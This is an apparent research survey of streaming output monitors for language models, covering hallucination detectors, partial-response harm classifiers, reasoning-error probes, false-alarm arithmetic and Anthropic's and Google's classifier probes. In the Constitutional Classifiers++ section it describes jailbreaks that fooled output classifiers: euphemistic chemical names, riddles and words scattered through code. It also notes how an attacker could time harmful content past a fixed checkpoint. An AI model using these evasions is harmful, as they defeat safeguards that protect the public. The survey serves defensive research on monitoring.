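Most of the improvement came from the evidence. Giving the model documents before it wrote worked about as well as checking each sentence afterwards. Doing both removed a further 34% of the unsupported facts for Llama and 42% for GPT-3.5. These gains may partly reflect omissions, since FActScore measures only the share of stated facts that have support. Dropping a doubtful detail can therefore raise the score as much as correcting it.

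The effect of the timing of repairs is harder to judge. An earlier method that edits finished biographies reached only 37.8 with Llama and 74.3 with GPT-3.5, far below EVER. The gap is so large that differences in how the two methods search and rewrite probably explain some of it. EVER got 42.3% of multi-step reasoning questions exactly right, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which corrects the whole chain of reasoning at once. But CRITIC searched Google, while EVER used documents from the dataset, so the two-point difference isn't good evidence that repairing each step works better.

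EVER took 115 to 196 seconds per biography with GPT-3.5. For an eight-sentence biography, even the fastest version would take about 14 seconds per sentence. Kang and colleagues also did the checking in advance, by training Llama 2 7B to prefer repaired biographies to unrepaired ones. This raised its score from 36.8 to as much as 53.9. The trained model needs no search when it writes, but almost half of its facts still lacked support.

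Later work has tried to remove the pauses. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes Streaming-VR, a 2025 system in which a second language model verifies and refines new text while the first keeps writing. Text that passes the check causes no interruption, but if the two models share processors, the check can still slow the writing by using some of their capacity.

### Comparing an answer with supplied documents

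Checking statements is much easier when the system already has the evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system gives the model relevant documents along with the question. For example, a company might supply its refund policy to a customer service chatbot. The checker then only has to decide whether the documents support the answer and doesn't need to search the web.

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained ModernBERT, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, on RAGTruth, the dataset of human-labelled answers that *Grounding Probes* also used. The resulting detector receives the documents, question and answer together and gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. It joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a single highlighted passage. In one RAGTruth example, the source describes a quartile that splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest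 25%)" of the data, but the answer has "highest 75%", and the correct label covers only those two words.

The larger version has 396 million parameters and reached an F1 of 79.2% at deciding whether an answer contained any unsupported text. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to find hallucinations, reached 63.4%. It caught 98% of the answers with unsupported text, but more than half of the answers it flagged had none. A detector based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than both, at 83.9%.

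LettuceDetect was much less accurate at identifying exactly which words were unsupported, with an F1 of 58.9%. It missed nearly half of the unsupported text (54% recall), and about a third of what it highlighted was supported (65% precision). Its accuracy on whole answers also depended on the task, with an F1 of 88.5% when models turned structured business data into text but only 59.7% when they summarized news.

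The two versions of LettuceDetect process 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor, so speed is less of a problem than it is for web search, and a service could run either version after every sentence. But ModernBERT uses the words on both sides of a token, and Kovács and Recski trained and tested LettuceDetect on complete answers. Its accuracy could be lower on the first half of an answer, as it was for the harm classifiers that Li and colleagues tested on partial text.

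*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) notes that LettuceDetect now supports seven languages and adds Icelandic and Danish. To get training data, its researchers had a language model write false answers with the errors marked. This is far cheaper than human labelling, though errors written on request may not resemble the ones models make by accident.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the documents influence each token. A token that comes from the documents should depend on them more than an invented one does. But when a model takes a name from a document and then repeats it, the repeated name depends mostly on the answer's own earlier words. CORTEX therefore also traces the documents' influence through those words, which reduces false alarms. Finally, it smooths the scores, because unsupported tokens tend to come in groups. The researchers report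 large improvements on two RAG benchmarks with three language models. However, a token can be strongly influenced by a document and still misstate what it says. The words "highest 75%" misquote their source, but the source probably influenced them strongly.

### Faithful but false

All of these detectors test whether an answer is faithful, meaning that its source supports it, but a faithful answer can still be false. Suppose a tourist leaflet says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, when it actually opened in 1932. A chatbot that relies on the leaflet and answers "1923" is faithful to its source but wrong. If it answered "1932", LettuceDetect would be right to flag the answer even though it is true, because its task is to compare the text with the leaflet.

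Min, Krishna and colleagues found a case where Wikipedia contradicted itself. Perplexity AI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various debutant director awards", which matched a sentence on Wikipedia. But a Wikipedia table correctly listed only one such award. A checker would have wrongly approved the claim if it had retrieved the sentence instead of the table.

The published example marks only "highest 75%" as an error in the quartile answer, but the answer also wrongly calls the median "the middle value of the lower half", which is the first quartile. Either the annotator missed this mistake or one of the supplied passages contained it too.

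FActScore acknowledges this limitation. It measures whether a source that users consider trustworthy supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. It also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a given fact. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions, which are reasonable for dates of birth but not for contested history or medical questions on which studies disagree.

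### When the evidence is wrong or missing

The main objection to outside evidence is that a search can return the wrong page or nothing useful. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Google sometimes returned passages for and against the same claim, which could reverse the verdict. Obeso and colleagues' web-search labeling also rejected some correct details. Search gives less protection, too, if the checker retrieves the same page that taught the model its error, because that page will confirm the mistake.

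Missing evidence seems to be the more common problem. Kang and colleagues examined 300 details that EVER had marked "not enough information". In 65% of cases, the search results had nothing about the detail. Another 15% required further inference, 9% were matters of opinion, and in 11% the evidence settled the question but EVER had missed it.

A claim's absence from relevant sources is sometimes good evidence that it is wrong. Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films, but her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her, so the claim was probably false. However, annotators also rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his page didn't mention it, even though the newspaper's page did. An obscure person or a recent event may have no page.

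A checker therefore needs a separate result for statements it finds no evidence for or against. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a system that retrieves five web pages for each fact, picks one passage and edits the fact if it conflicts with that passage. The system has only two verdicts, conflict and no conflict, so an invented detail that no page mentions could pass. FActScore would count that detail as unsupported, but it would also count many true details as unsupported because its source leaves them out. A service that stopped an answer whenever it found an unsupported detail would interrupt readers most often on obscure subjects, where models make the most mistakes but correct answers are also hardest to confirm.

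## How early harm or falsehood can be recognised in an unfinished response

A monitor can stop a response early only if the evidence of a problem appears early. Many harmful responses can be recognised from their first few words. Others start harmlessly and become dangerous several paragraphs in, and some sentences become false only with their last word.

### What the first third of a response reveals

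In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a response a classifier needs. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 27 billion parameters. About half of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their source datasets. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled the 41,944 responses, and two people checked a sample of 1,050. The two people agreed with each other 93% of the time, and each agreed with Gemini at least that often.

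Only 1,535 responses (3.66%) were harmful. The prompt's label matched the response's label in 50.5% of cases, mostly because the models gave safe answers to malicious prompts. A filter that rejected every malicious prompt would therefore block mostly safe answers. The 50.5% somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because two of the four source datasets use "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions, not for requests for harmful content. The models also often failed on different prompts. At least one of the seven gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

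The researchers then trained five classifiers on complete responses and tested them on the first 10% of each response, the first 20%, and so on. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the classifier catches more harmful responses. If a classifier ranks ten responses by risk and the two harmful ones come first and fourth, precision is 1 when it has caught one and 0.5 when it has caught both, so the AUPRC is about 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. Random scores give an AUPRC close to the base rate of harmful responses, about 0.04 in this study, compared with 0.5 for AUC.

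Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had on full responses. The best of them, a retrained Llama Guard 3, scored about 0.78 at that point and 0.885 on the full text. With the full text and a fixed threshold, it caught 88% of the harmful responses, and 75% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

Some of this early performance came from the prompt. Four of the five classifiers reached 55% to 72% of their final AUPRC before the model had written anything. The fifth, Llama Guard, scored 0.05 on the prompt alone, barely better than chance, so almost all of its later score came from the response.

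Text that is still harmless can also give an early signal. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model begins "I can't help" and another begins "Sure! Here is how". Neither opening contains instructions, but together with the request they show which model is going to comply. A classifier that separates refusals from compliance will do well early on such data. It would have much more trouble telling apart two helpful answers about pesticides, one of which later turns into a recipe for poison.

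Mishra and colleagues didn't run a monitor that stops responses, so they have no figures for how many safe answers it would interrupt or how much harmful text it would let through. A live service also can't check a response at 30% of its length, because nobody knows the length until the model has finished. It would have to check after a fixed number of tokens, and an attacker who knew that number could get the model to put the harmful part after that point.

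### A monitor that judged the prompt

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) show how a monitor can seem to recognise harm early while mostly ignoring the response. The monitor is a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters that scores every token. All three researchers work at Astroware AI, which develops it.

As with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the training labels change at the onset, the point in a response where the harmful content begins. If a response says "I can't help with that, but here is how people usually do it" and then gives a procedure, the onset is the start of the procedure. In responses that change from safe to unsafe, errors within 16 tokens of the onset count five times as much in the loss, so that the monitor learns when to raise an alarm.

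The first training set had 478,532 responses, 144,721 of them unsafe. Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses had any safe text before the harmful part began. The rest were harmful from the first token, partly because the researchers used models with weakened safety training, and such models tend to start answering a dangerous request at once. A monitor can do well on such data by learning which prompts lead to harmful answers.

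To test for this shortcut, the researchers built 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses to it, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. A monitor gets a pair right only if it flags the harmful response and leaves the safe one alone. The monitor trained on the first dataset, which the researchers call the base guard, got these results:

| Responses flagged | Share of pairs |
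|---|---:|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The base guard gave the same verdict on both responses in 86% of pairs. A monitor that used only the prompt would do so in every pair, so the guard made some use of the response, but not much. Its alarms on the harmful responses also came too soon, at a median of 40 tokens before the onset of harm, though they would score very well on a measure that rewards early alarms.

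### Teaching the monitor to read the response

Lenin and colleagues then used the base guard's mistakes to build a corrective dataset of 106,043 responses. Each safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length. About half of the unsafe responses open with safe text, such as a caveat or an overview. The researchers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began.

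Two failed attempts show why the twins have to be so similar. In the first, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the monitor began to treat whole topics as safe. In the second, one model wrote the safe twins and another wrote the unsafe ones. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on six standard benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers suspect that the monitor had partly learned to distinguish the two models' writing styles.

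The monitor's weights are the average of the base guard's weights and those of a copy trained on the corrective data. It halts a response if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Scores of 0.30 and 0.98 would stop a response at the second token, and so would 0.72 and 0.75, but 0.90 followed by 0.40 would not. The first condition is meant to catch very short harmful answers, and the second to catch text that gradually becomes harmful.

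Average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The final F1 is practically the same as that of the best full-response versions of Qwen3Guard (83.57) and higher than that of the best streaming version (81.0). The monitor still missed 30% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

These are the developer's own results, and the comparison favours HaloGuard. Some of the corrective training data was written to fix mistakes on the same six benchmarks. The researchers kept the test responses and near-copies of them out of the training data, but the corrective examples probably still raised HaloGuard's scores. The researchers also chose the two thresholds on the benchmarks. This seems to have made little difference, since F1 was 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, but that check doesn't measure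 the effect of the corrective data.

Averaging the weights also made the monitor worse at catching harm that begins partway through a response. In an earlier round of training, the averaged model caught 47.6% of such cases, while the purely corrective model caught 72.6%. But the averaged model had the higher benchmark F1, at 81.0 against 76.3. A developer choosing by F1 would therefore pick the model that missed more than half of these cases.

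### What early alarms in other studies mean

Most studies of streaming monitors use data in which harm starts early. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, notes that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the beginning. The Streaming Content Monitor read an average of 18% of a response before raising an alarm, so many of its alarms may have come well after the harm had begun.

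The Ant Group team built SingStreamBench to separate these cases. It has 210 manually checked responses, some of which have a long safe opening before the harm. Others are safe refusals of dangerous requests, or safe continuations of openings that also appear in harmful responses. To find where harm began, a language model processed each response one sentence at a time until it classified the accumulated text as unsafe.

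The team calculated two AUCs. The response AUC measures how often a monitor scores a harmful response above a safe one. The token AUC measures the same for individual tokens, and its safe tokens include those at the start of a harmful response.

| Monitor | FineHarm, response AUC | FineHarm, token AUC | SingStreamBench, response AUC | SingStreamBench, token AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.868 |
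| Kelp, retrained by Ant Group | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.994 | 0.909 |
| SingProbe | 0.996 | 0.955 | 0.992 | 0.960 |

On FineHarm, the three monitors perform almost identically. On SingStreamBench, Kelp is slightly better than SingProbe at identifying harmful responses but clearly worse at locating the harm within them. SingProbe's lead in locating harm should be read with some caution because its developers designed the benchmark. They also inspected FineHarm's word labels by hand and found substantial noise, so those labels are a poor guide to exactly where harm begins.

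*NExT-Guard*, which introduces another rival monitor, reports a test suggesting that some streaming monitors stop responses too soon. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to raise their alarms before that token. The paper attributes this to the monitors reacting to keywords. The annotators worked only on responses where the unsafe part was easy to find, so the result may not apply to subtler ones. It is also in tension with the Qwen team's own test, in which most first alarms fell within the first unsafe sentence.

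As with Anthropic's output classifier, an alarm raised before the harmful content begins can spare the reader all of the harm, but it can also cut off a safe response that starts the same way. SentGuard caught roughly 90% of unsafe responses within two chunks. Such percentages are therefore more informative when the same test includes safe responses with similar openings.

### Predicting the rest of the answer

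A monitor can handle an ambiguous opening by predicting what comes next. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that stops a response at the word "overdose" when the response is about preventing overdoses. Its system adds a second check to Qwen3Guard-Stream. When Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a token, a copy of the same model with extra trained weights briefly summarises how the response is likely to continue, reasons about the text so far and the summary, and gives its own verdict. The system halts the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

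To train the second check, the researchers cut responses off at random points. GPT-4o wrote a summary of the likely continuation and an argument about its safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded those that didn't match.

They also changed how the first monitor learns. During training, a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. The researchers calculated a gradient g_r from the reasoning examples and a gradient g_s from ordinary token labels, and kept only the part of g_r that lies along g_s:

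c = (g_r · g_s) / ‖g_s‖²

update = g_s + c · g_s = (1 + c) · g_s

This is meant to keep what the monitor learns about safety from the reasoning examples and leave out what it learns about predicting text. But in the formula, the reasoning examples can only scale an update whose direction the token labels have already determined.

The table shows results for the smallest monitor (0.6 billion parameters) when it protected two chat models. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but sensitive requests that ended in a refusal, and attack success is the share of disguised harmful requests that got through. GPT-5 judged both.

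| System | Over-refusal, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Over-refusal, DeepSeek-R1 | Attack success, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original monitor | 28.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.6% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 6.4% |
| FreoStream without the second check | 28.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% | 6.5% |
| FreoStream without the new training method | 7.1% | 17.1% | 9.3% | 8.7% |

The second check accounts for nearly all of the drop in over-refusal, and the new training method accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success. The experiment doesn't show whether predicting how the response will continue helps, because removing the second check also removes the reasoning and the second verdict. A second verdict without any prediction might also have overruled many false alarms. A fairer test would keep the reasoning and remove only the prediction.

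The second check also takes time. Wang and colleagues keep the delay small by letting the chat model continue writing while the check runs. But if the check has to write 100 tokens at the same speed as the chat model, the user will receive another 100 tokens of a harmful response before the system stops it, unless a buffer holds them back.

### When a sentence becomes false

False statements also go wrong at a particular point, which depends on the kind of error. If a model writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923", the sentence can still be true after "19", because the bridge opened in 1932. The error appears with "23", and an entity probe could flag it there, before the sentence ends.

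The sentence "Sydney has a famous bridge and a famous opera house, and the opera house opened first" is false only because of its last word. Both buildings are real, and the sentence contains no wrong name, date or number. But the opera house opened in 1973, after the bridge, so the sentence would have been true if it had ended in "later".

| Text so far | Can the sentence still be true? |
|---|---|
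| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 19 | Yes |
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 | Only if later words qualify it |
| Sydney has a famous bridge and a famous opera house, and the opera house opened | Yes |
| Sydney has a famous bridge and a famous opera house, and the opera house opened first | Only if later words qualify it |

A monitor that flagged the opera house sentence before the word "first" would be predicting an error the model had not yet made. This could be useful if the model's activations already indicated the wrong word, but the monitor would sometimes stop a sentence that was about to end correctly.

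Other relational errors appear sooner. In "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened after the opera house", the false claim is complete once the model names the second building. An entity probe can score a wrong name, such as the wrong architect, but it can't score a wrong "first" or "later" because neither word is an entity.

A sentence that gives a wrong date can still turn out to be true if it continues, for example, "according to a leaflet that got the year wrong". Such endings are rare in short factual answers, so flagging the digits as soon as they appear causes few false alarms. These endings are much more common when a model reasons at length before it answers.

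### Errors that later reasoning corrects

Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 112", then "wait, that should be 102", and finishes with 102. A monitor that stops the response at 112 correctly identifies a false step, but it also prevents the model from reaching the correct answer.

Some research on reasoning rules out recovery from an error by definition. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assumes that once a chain of reasoning contains an error, every continuation of it is also erroneous. That rule is sensible for marking a proof in which each line depends on the one before, but it doesn't fit models that try out an idea and then drop it.

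Reasoning models check their work often. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split 1,260 chains of reasoning into steps and map how each step depends on earlier ones. The chains came from five models working on mathematics, science and debate questions. On average, the models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per chain and the final answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right and more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. Most of the wrong steps that reasoning models wrote did not contribute to their final answers.

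*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 chains of reasoning and found 24 that contained an error but ended in the correct answer. In eight of these, the model was only exploring an idea or fixed the error before its conclusion. In another seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in seven more it was a slip in calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for the answer. A monitor that halted at the first error would therefore have cut off 22 chains that reached the correct answer by a valid argument.

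In *AbductionBench* (2026), however, which tests whether models can find the best explanation for a set of observations, backtracking and expressions of doubt near the middle of the reasoning were more common in chains that ended in a wrong answer. Unresolved contradictions were more common in those chains from the first steps, which made them the earliest warning sign.

The timing of the corrections may explain part of the difference. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at problems from a mathematics competition. A single early correction often appeared in reasoning that led to a correct answer, while wrong answers more often followed serious backtracking that came late and in clusters. Abandoning attempts based on these clusters worked better than a simple length limit in the early and middle parts of the reasoning. A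 monitor could therefore let one correction pass and flag the response when several occur close together.

Early errors are also easier to miss. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes probes trained on more than 10,000 chains of reasoning labelled by Claude 4.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe that scored individual steps caught 31% to 34% of the false steps in the first third of the reasoning and more than 80% in the last third. Its precision stayed at about 75%, but its AUC fell from about 0.89 to 0.82, so it got slightly worse at ranking false steps above correct ones. Recall probably rose because the threshold was fixed while scores in general increased as the reasoning went on. A lower threshold for early steps might catch more of the early errors but also raise more false alarms.

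The same work trained another probe to estimate whether the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong. In one example, the model made an error and then corrected it. The score for individual steps dropped right after the correction, but the overall score came down only after several more correct steps. A monitor that relied on the overall score could stop the model after it had fixed its mistake.

Many failed attempts offer no clear point at which to stop. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 wrong solutions and found an identifiable false equation in only 32.9% of them. In about half of those, the false equation was the first step, so at most 16% of the 1,068 had a correct beginning that a repair could have kept. The model tested was weak, averaging 27.8% accuracy, and a stronger model may fail in other ways.

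A wrong answer can also take shape gradually. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured which option Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured at five points in its reasoning about multiple-choice questions on images. In 33.8% of its errors, the model had settled on its wrong answer by the halfway point and did not change it afterwards. In the other two-thirds, its preference could still change, so a monitor that read it halfway through would often have found a different answer from the final one.

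Stopping the reasoning early can produce wrong answers. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares methods that cut reasoning short to save computation, not because they detect a falsehood. With two open models, most of these methods failed mainly because they stopped before the model had reached a reliable answer. Letting the model continue is also risky, because further reasoning can lead it to abandon a correct answer. For one small Gemma 4 model, the rate of such errors was 3.1% on HaluEval and 19.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

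If the product hides the reasoning from the reader, a false step does no harm until it reaches the answer. A monitor can record the step, let the model continue and check whether the final answer depends on it. This uses more computation than halting at once, but the model may correct the error as it continues.

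## How often alarms are wrong, and what monitoring and stopping cost

Whether to stop a response at the first sign of trouble depends partly on how often the alarm is wrong. Because harmful responses are rare in ordinary use, a monitor can detect harm within a few words and still raise mostly false alarms. How much a false alarm matters depends on what the service does with it. A second check may clear the response before the reader notices, or the service may cut the response off and leave the customer paying for text they have to throw away.

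### Why most alarms can be false

Precision follows from the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N responses, N·b are harmful, and the monitor flags N·b·r of them. The other N·(1 − b) are acceptable, and the monitor wrongly flags N·(1 − b)·f of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms removes N:

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose that 100 of every million responses are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Per million responses, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so its precision is about 15%. The table shows the same monitor at different base rates. All the figures are illustrative.

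| Harmful responses per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 495 | 95% |
| 440,000 | 396,000 | 280 | 99.9% |

The last row has the same share of harmful responses as FineHarm, the dataset used for the Streaming Content Monitor. A monitor can look almost perfect on such a dataset, yet five of every six alarms it raises on ordinary traffic can be wrong.

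Even perfect recall, catching all 100 harmful responses, would raise the monitor's precision only from 15% to 17%. For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one acceptable response in 11,000.

A monitor with low precision can still be worth using. If it raises 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones, stopping every flagged response does more good than harm when preventing one harmful response is worth more than about 5.6 needless interruptions. Most people would accept far more false alarms per correct one to keep someone from learning how to make a nerve agent, but not to keep a reader from seeing a rude remark.

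### Many chances for a false alarm

A monitor that checks every name and date in an answer has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a correct entity with probability f, it passes that entity with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it passes all n entities with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that it stops a fully correct answer is therefore

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 10%, the best hallucination probes that Obeso and colleagues trained caught roughly 70% of the false entities in long answers. A service that halted at the first alarm with this threshold would stop about 96% of correct answers containing 30 entities, because only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, would pass without a false alarm. The table gives the share of correct answers stopped at several false positive rates.

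| Correct entities in the answer | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |

To stop no more than 5% of correct answers that contain 30 entities, the probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.17% per entity. That would require a much higher threshold, and the probe would then miss more of the false entities.

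In practice, a probe's errors are correlated, because a probe that wrongly flags one detail about an obscure village will probably wrongly flag the next one too. If the 30 entities fall into six groups of five, and the probe flags either all of a group or none of it, it stops 47% of correct answers. If it flags either all 30 or none, it stops 10%. Clustering therefore lowers the number of interrupted answers, but the interruptions then fall mostly on particular subjects.

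The same formula applies to people who use a service often. If every harmless request has a 0.05% chance of a wrongful stop, someone who sends 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of at least one. Here too the errors cluster, so a toxicologist may be wrongly stopped every week while someone who asks for recipes may never be.

### Test sets and real traffic

An average error rate can hide serious errors that affect particular groups, such as Perspective's false alarms on phrases that mention race or sexuality. Classifiers can make similar mistakes with dialects, because a word that is an insult in one community may be a friendly greeting in another. If most labellers come from the first community, the classifier will learn to treat the greeting as an insult.

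Suppose that 5% of messages are in such a dialect and that a classifier wrongly flags 10% of them, but only 0.5% of other messages. Its overall false positive rate is just under 1%, but speakers of the dialect are 20 times as likely to be wrongly interrupted. The operator will notice this only by measuring the false positive rate separately for each group, which requires enough harmless text from both.

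Human labellers also disagree about what counts as harmful. Two people checked a sample of responses for Mishra and colleagues and gave different labels to 7% of them. No monitor can agree with both people on those responses, so a difference of a point or two between monitors on a test set may depend on whose labels the test uses.

Recall is especially hard to measure on real traffic. The monitor in the first illustration misses 10 harmful responses per million. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged responses would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one harmful response. If the reviewer misjudged 1% of the harmless responses, they would wrongly report about 100 as harmful. Developers therefore tend to estimate recall from staged attacks, and on real traffic they report the refusal rate, the share of all requests that the system stops, rightly or wrongly.

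When almost all requests are harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate. A system that refuses 0.05% of requests, for example, wrongly refuses at most about 0.05% of the harmless ones. But the refusal rate doesn't determine precision, because the refused requests could all come from attackers or all from chemistry students asking legitimate questions.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

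One way to get fewer false alarms at a lower cost is two-stage monitoring. A cheap monitor checks everything and sends only suspicious cases to a more accurate and expensive judge. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per response, the judge costs c₂, and the cheap monitor sends on a share e of all responses, the average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂

Suppose the low-compute monitor flags 99% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. Of the flagged responses, the judge confirms 91% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. If the service stops a response only when both flag it, overall recall is 0.99 × 0.91, or about 90%, and the false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. These rates match those of the single monitor in the first illustration, but here the judge checks only about one response in 20.

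The judge checks only the responses that the lightweight monitor flags. The monitor can therefore raise 100 false alarms for every one that reaches a reader, but it must miss few harmful responses, because the judge won't catch those it misses.

### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a cheaper version of the system that had added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude in 2025. Both versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

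The earlier output classifier read the response without the prompt. Attackers had learned to exploit this by asking Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", or to answer in a riddle, so that the response looked harmless by itself. They also hid forbidden questions from the prompt classifier by scattering the words through a computer program and asking Claude to put them back together.

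The researchers replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. Testers then found serious vulnerabilities at about half the previous rate, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the two it replaced. The researchers reduced the cost with a two-stage system, in which a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive, checked every exchange and sent roughly 10% to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the two-stage system costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report.

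They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the answer. The probe takes almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic goes to the larger classifier, so the compute needed falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

#### Training the probe to avoid false alarms

During training, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token isn't enough to flag an exchange. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

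The other protection is for harmless openings, which Anthropic's 2025 output classifier learned to distrust if they often led to harm. The probe's labels also cover whole exchanges, but its training gives each token t a weight

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all scored tokens s, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The researchers set τ to 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has just two scored positions, a harmless opening with a score of −3 and a dangerous passage with a score of 2. Their exponentials are 0.05 and 7.39, so the opening gets less than 1% of the weight. The probe can score it as harmless almost without penalty.

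In a harmless exchange, training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring token, where the probe came closest to a false alarm.

#### Results on real traffic

When the probe sends an exchange on, the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The larger classifier's result therefore can't simply override the probe's. The researchers combined the two because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored attack attempts, the probe alone did almost as well as the larger classifier, but it flagged harmless science questions more often.

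Anthropic tested the finished system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which scores real requests without acting on the results. Out of every million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second check, and the system would refuse about 500. The second check cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged.

| System | Cost relative to the last generation | Refusal rate on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
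|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation (separate prompt and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The finished system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. If the last-generation system still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the finished system would add less than 1%.

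The improvement in refusals is less clear. Sharma and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% they reported in 2025, but their last-generation system refused only 0.073% in the new comparison. Most of the drop therefore came before the change in design. The finished system also refuses more than the two systems in the middle of the table. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many of the refused queries were harmless.

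The evidence that the probe made the system harder to attack is also weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be luck. No tester found a method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-classifier system either, though experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

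The paper also shows that two monitors with equal false alarm rates on a public dataset can interrupt very different numbers of customers. The researchers set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the last-generation system refused almost twice as many queries as the exchange classifier.

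### Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind took a similar approach to cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a prompt. The probes can block a request before the model starts answering but can't stop an answer midway. Google has since added probes based on this work to public versions of Gemini.

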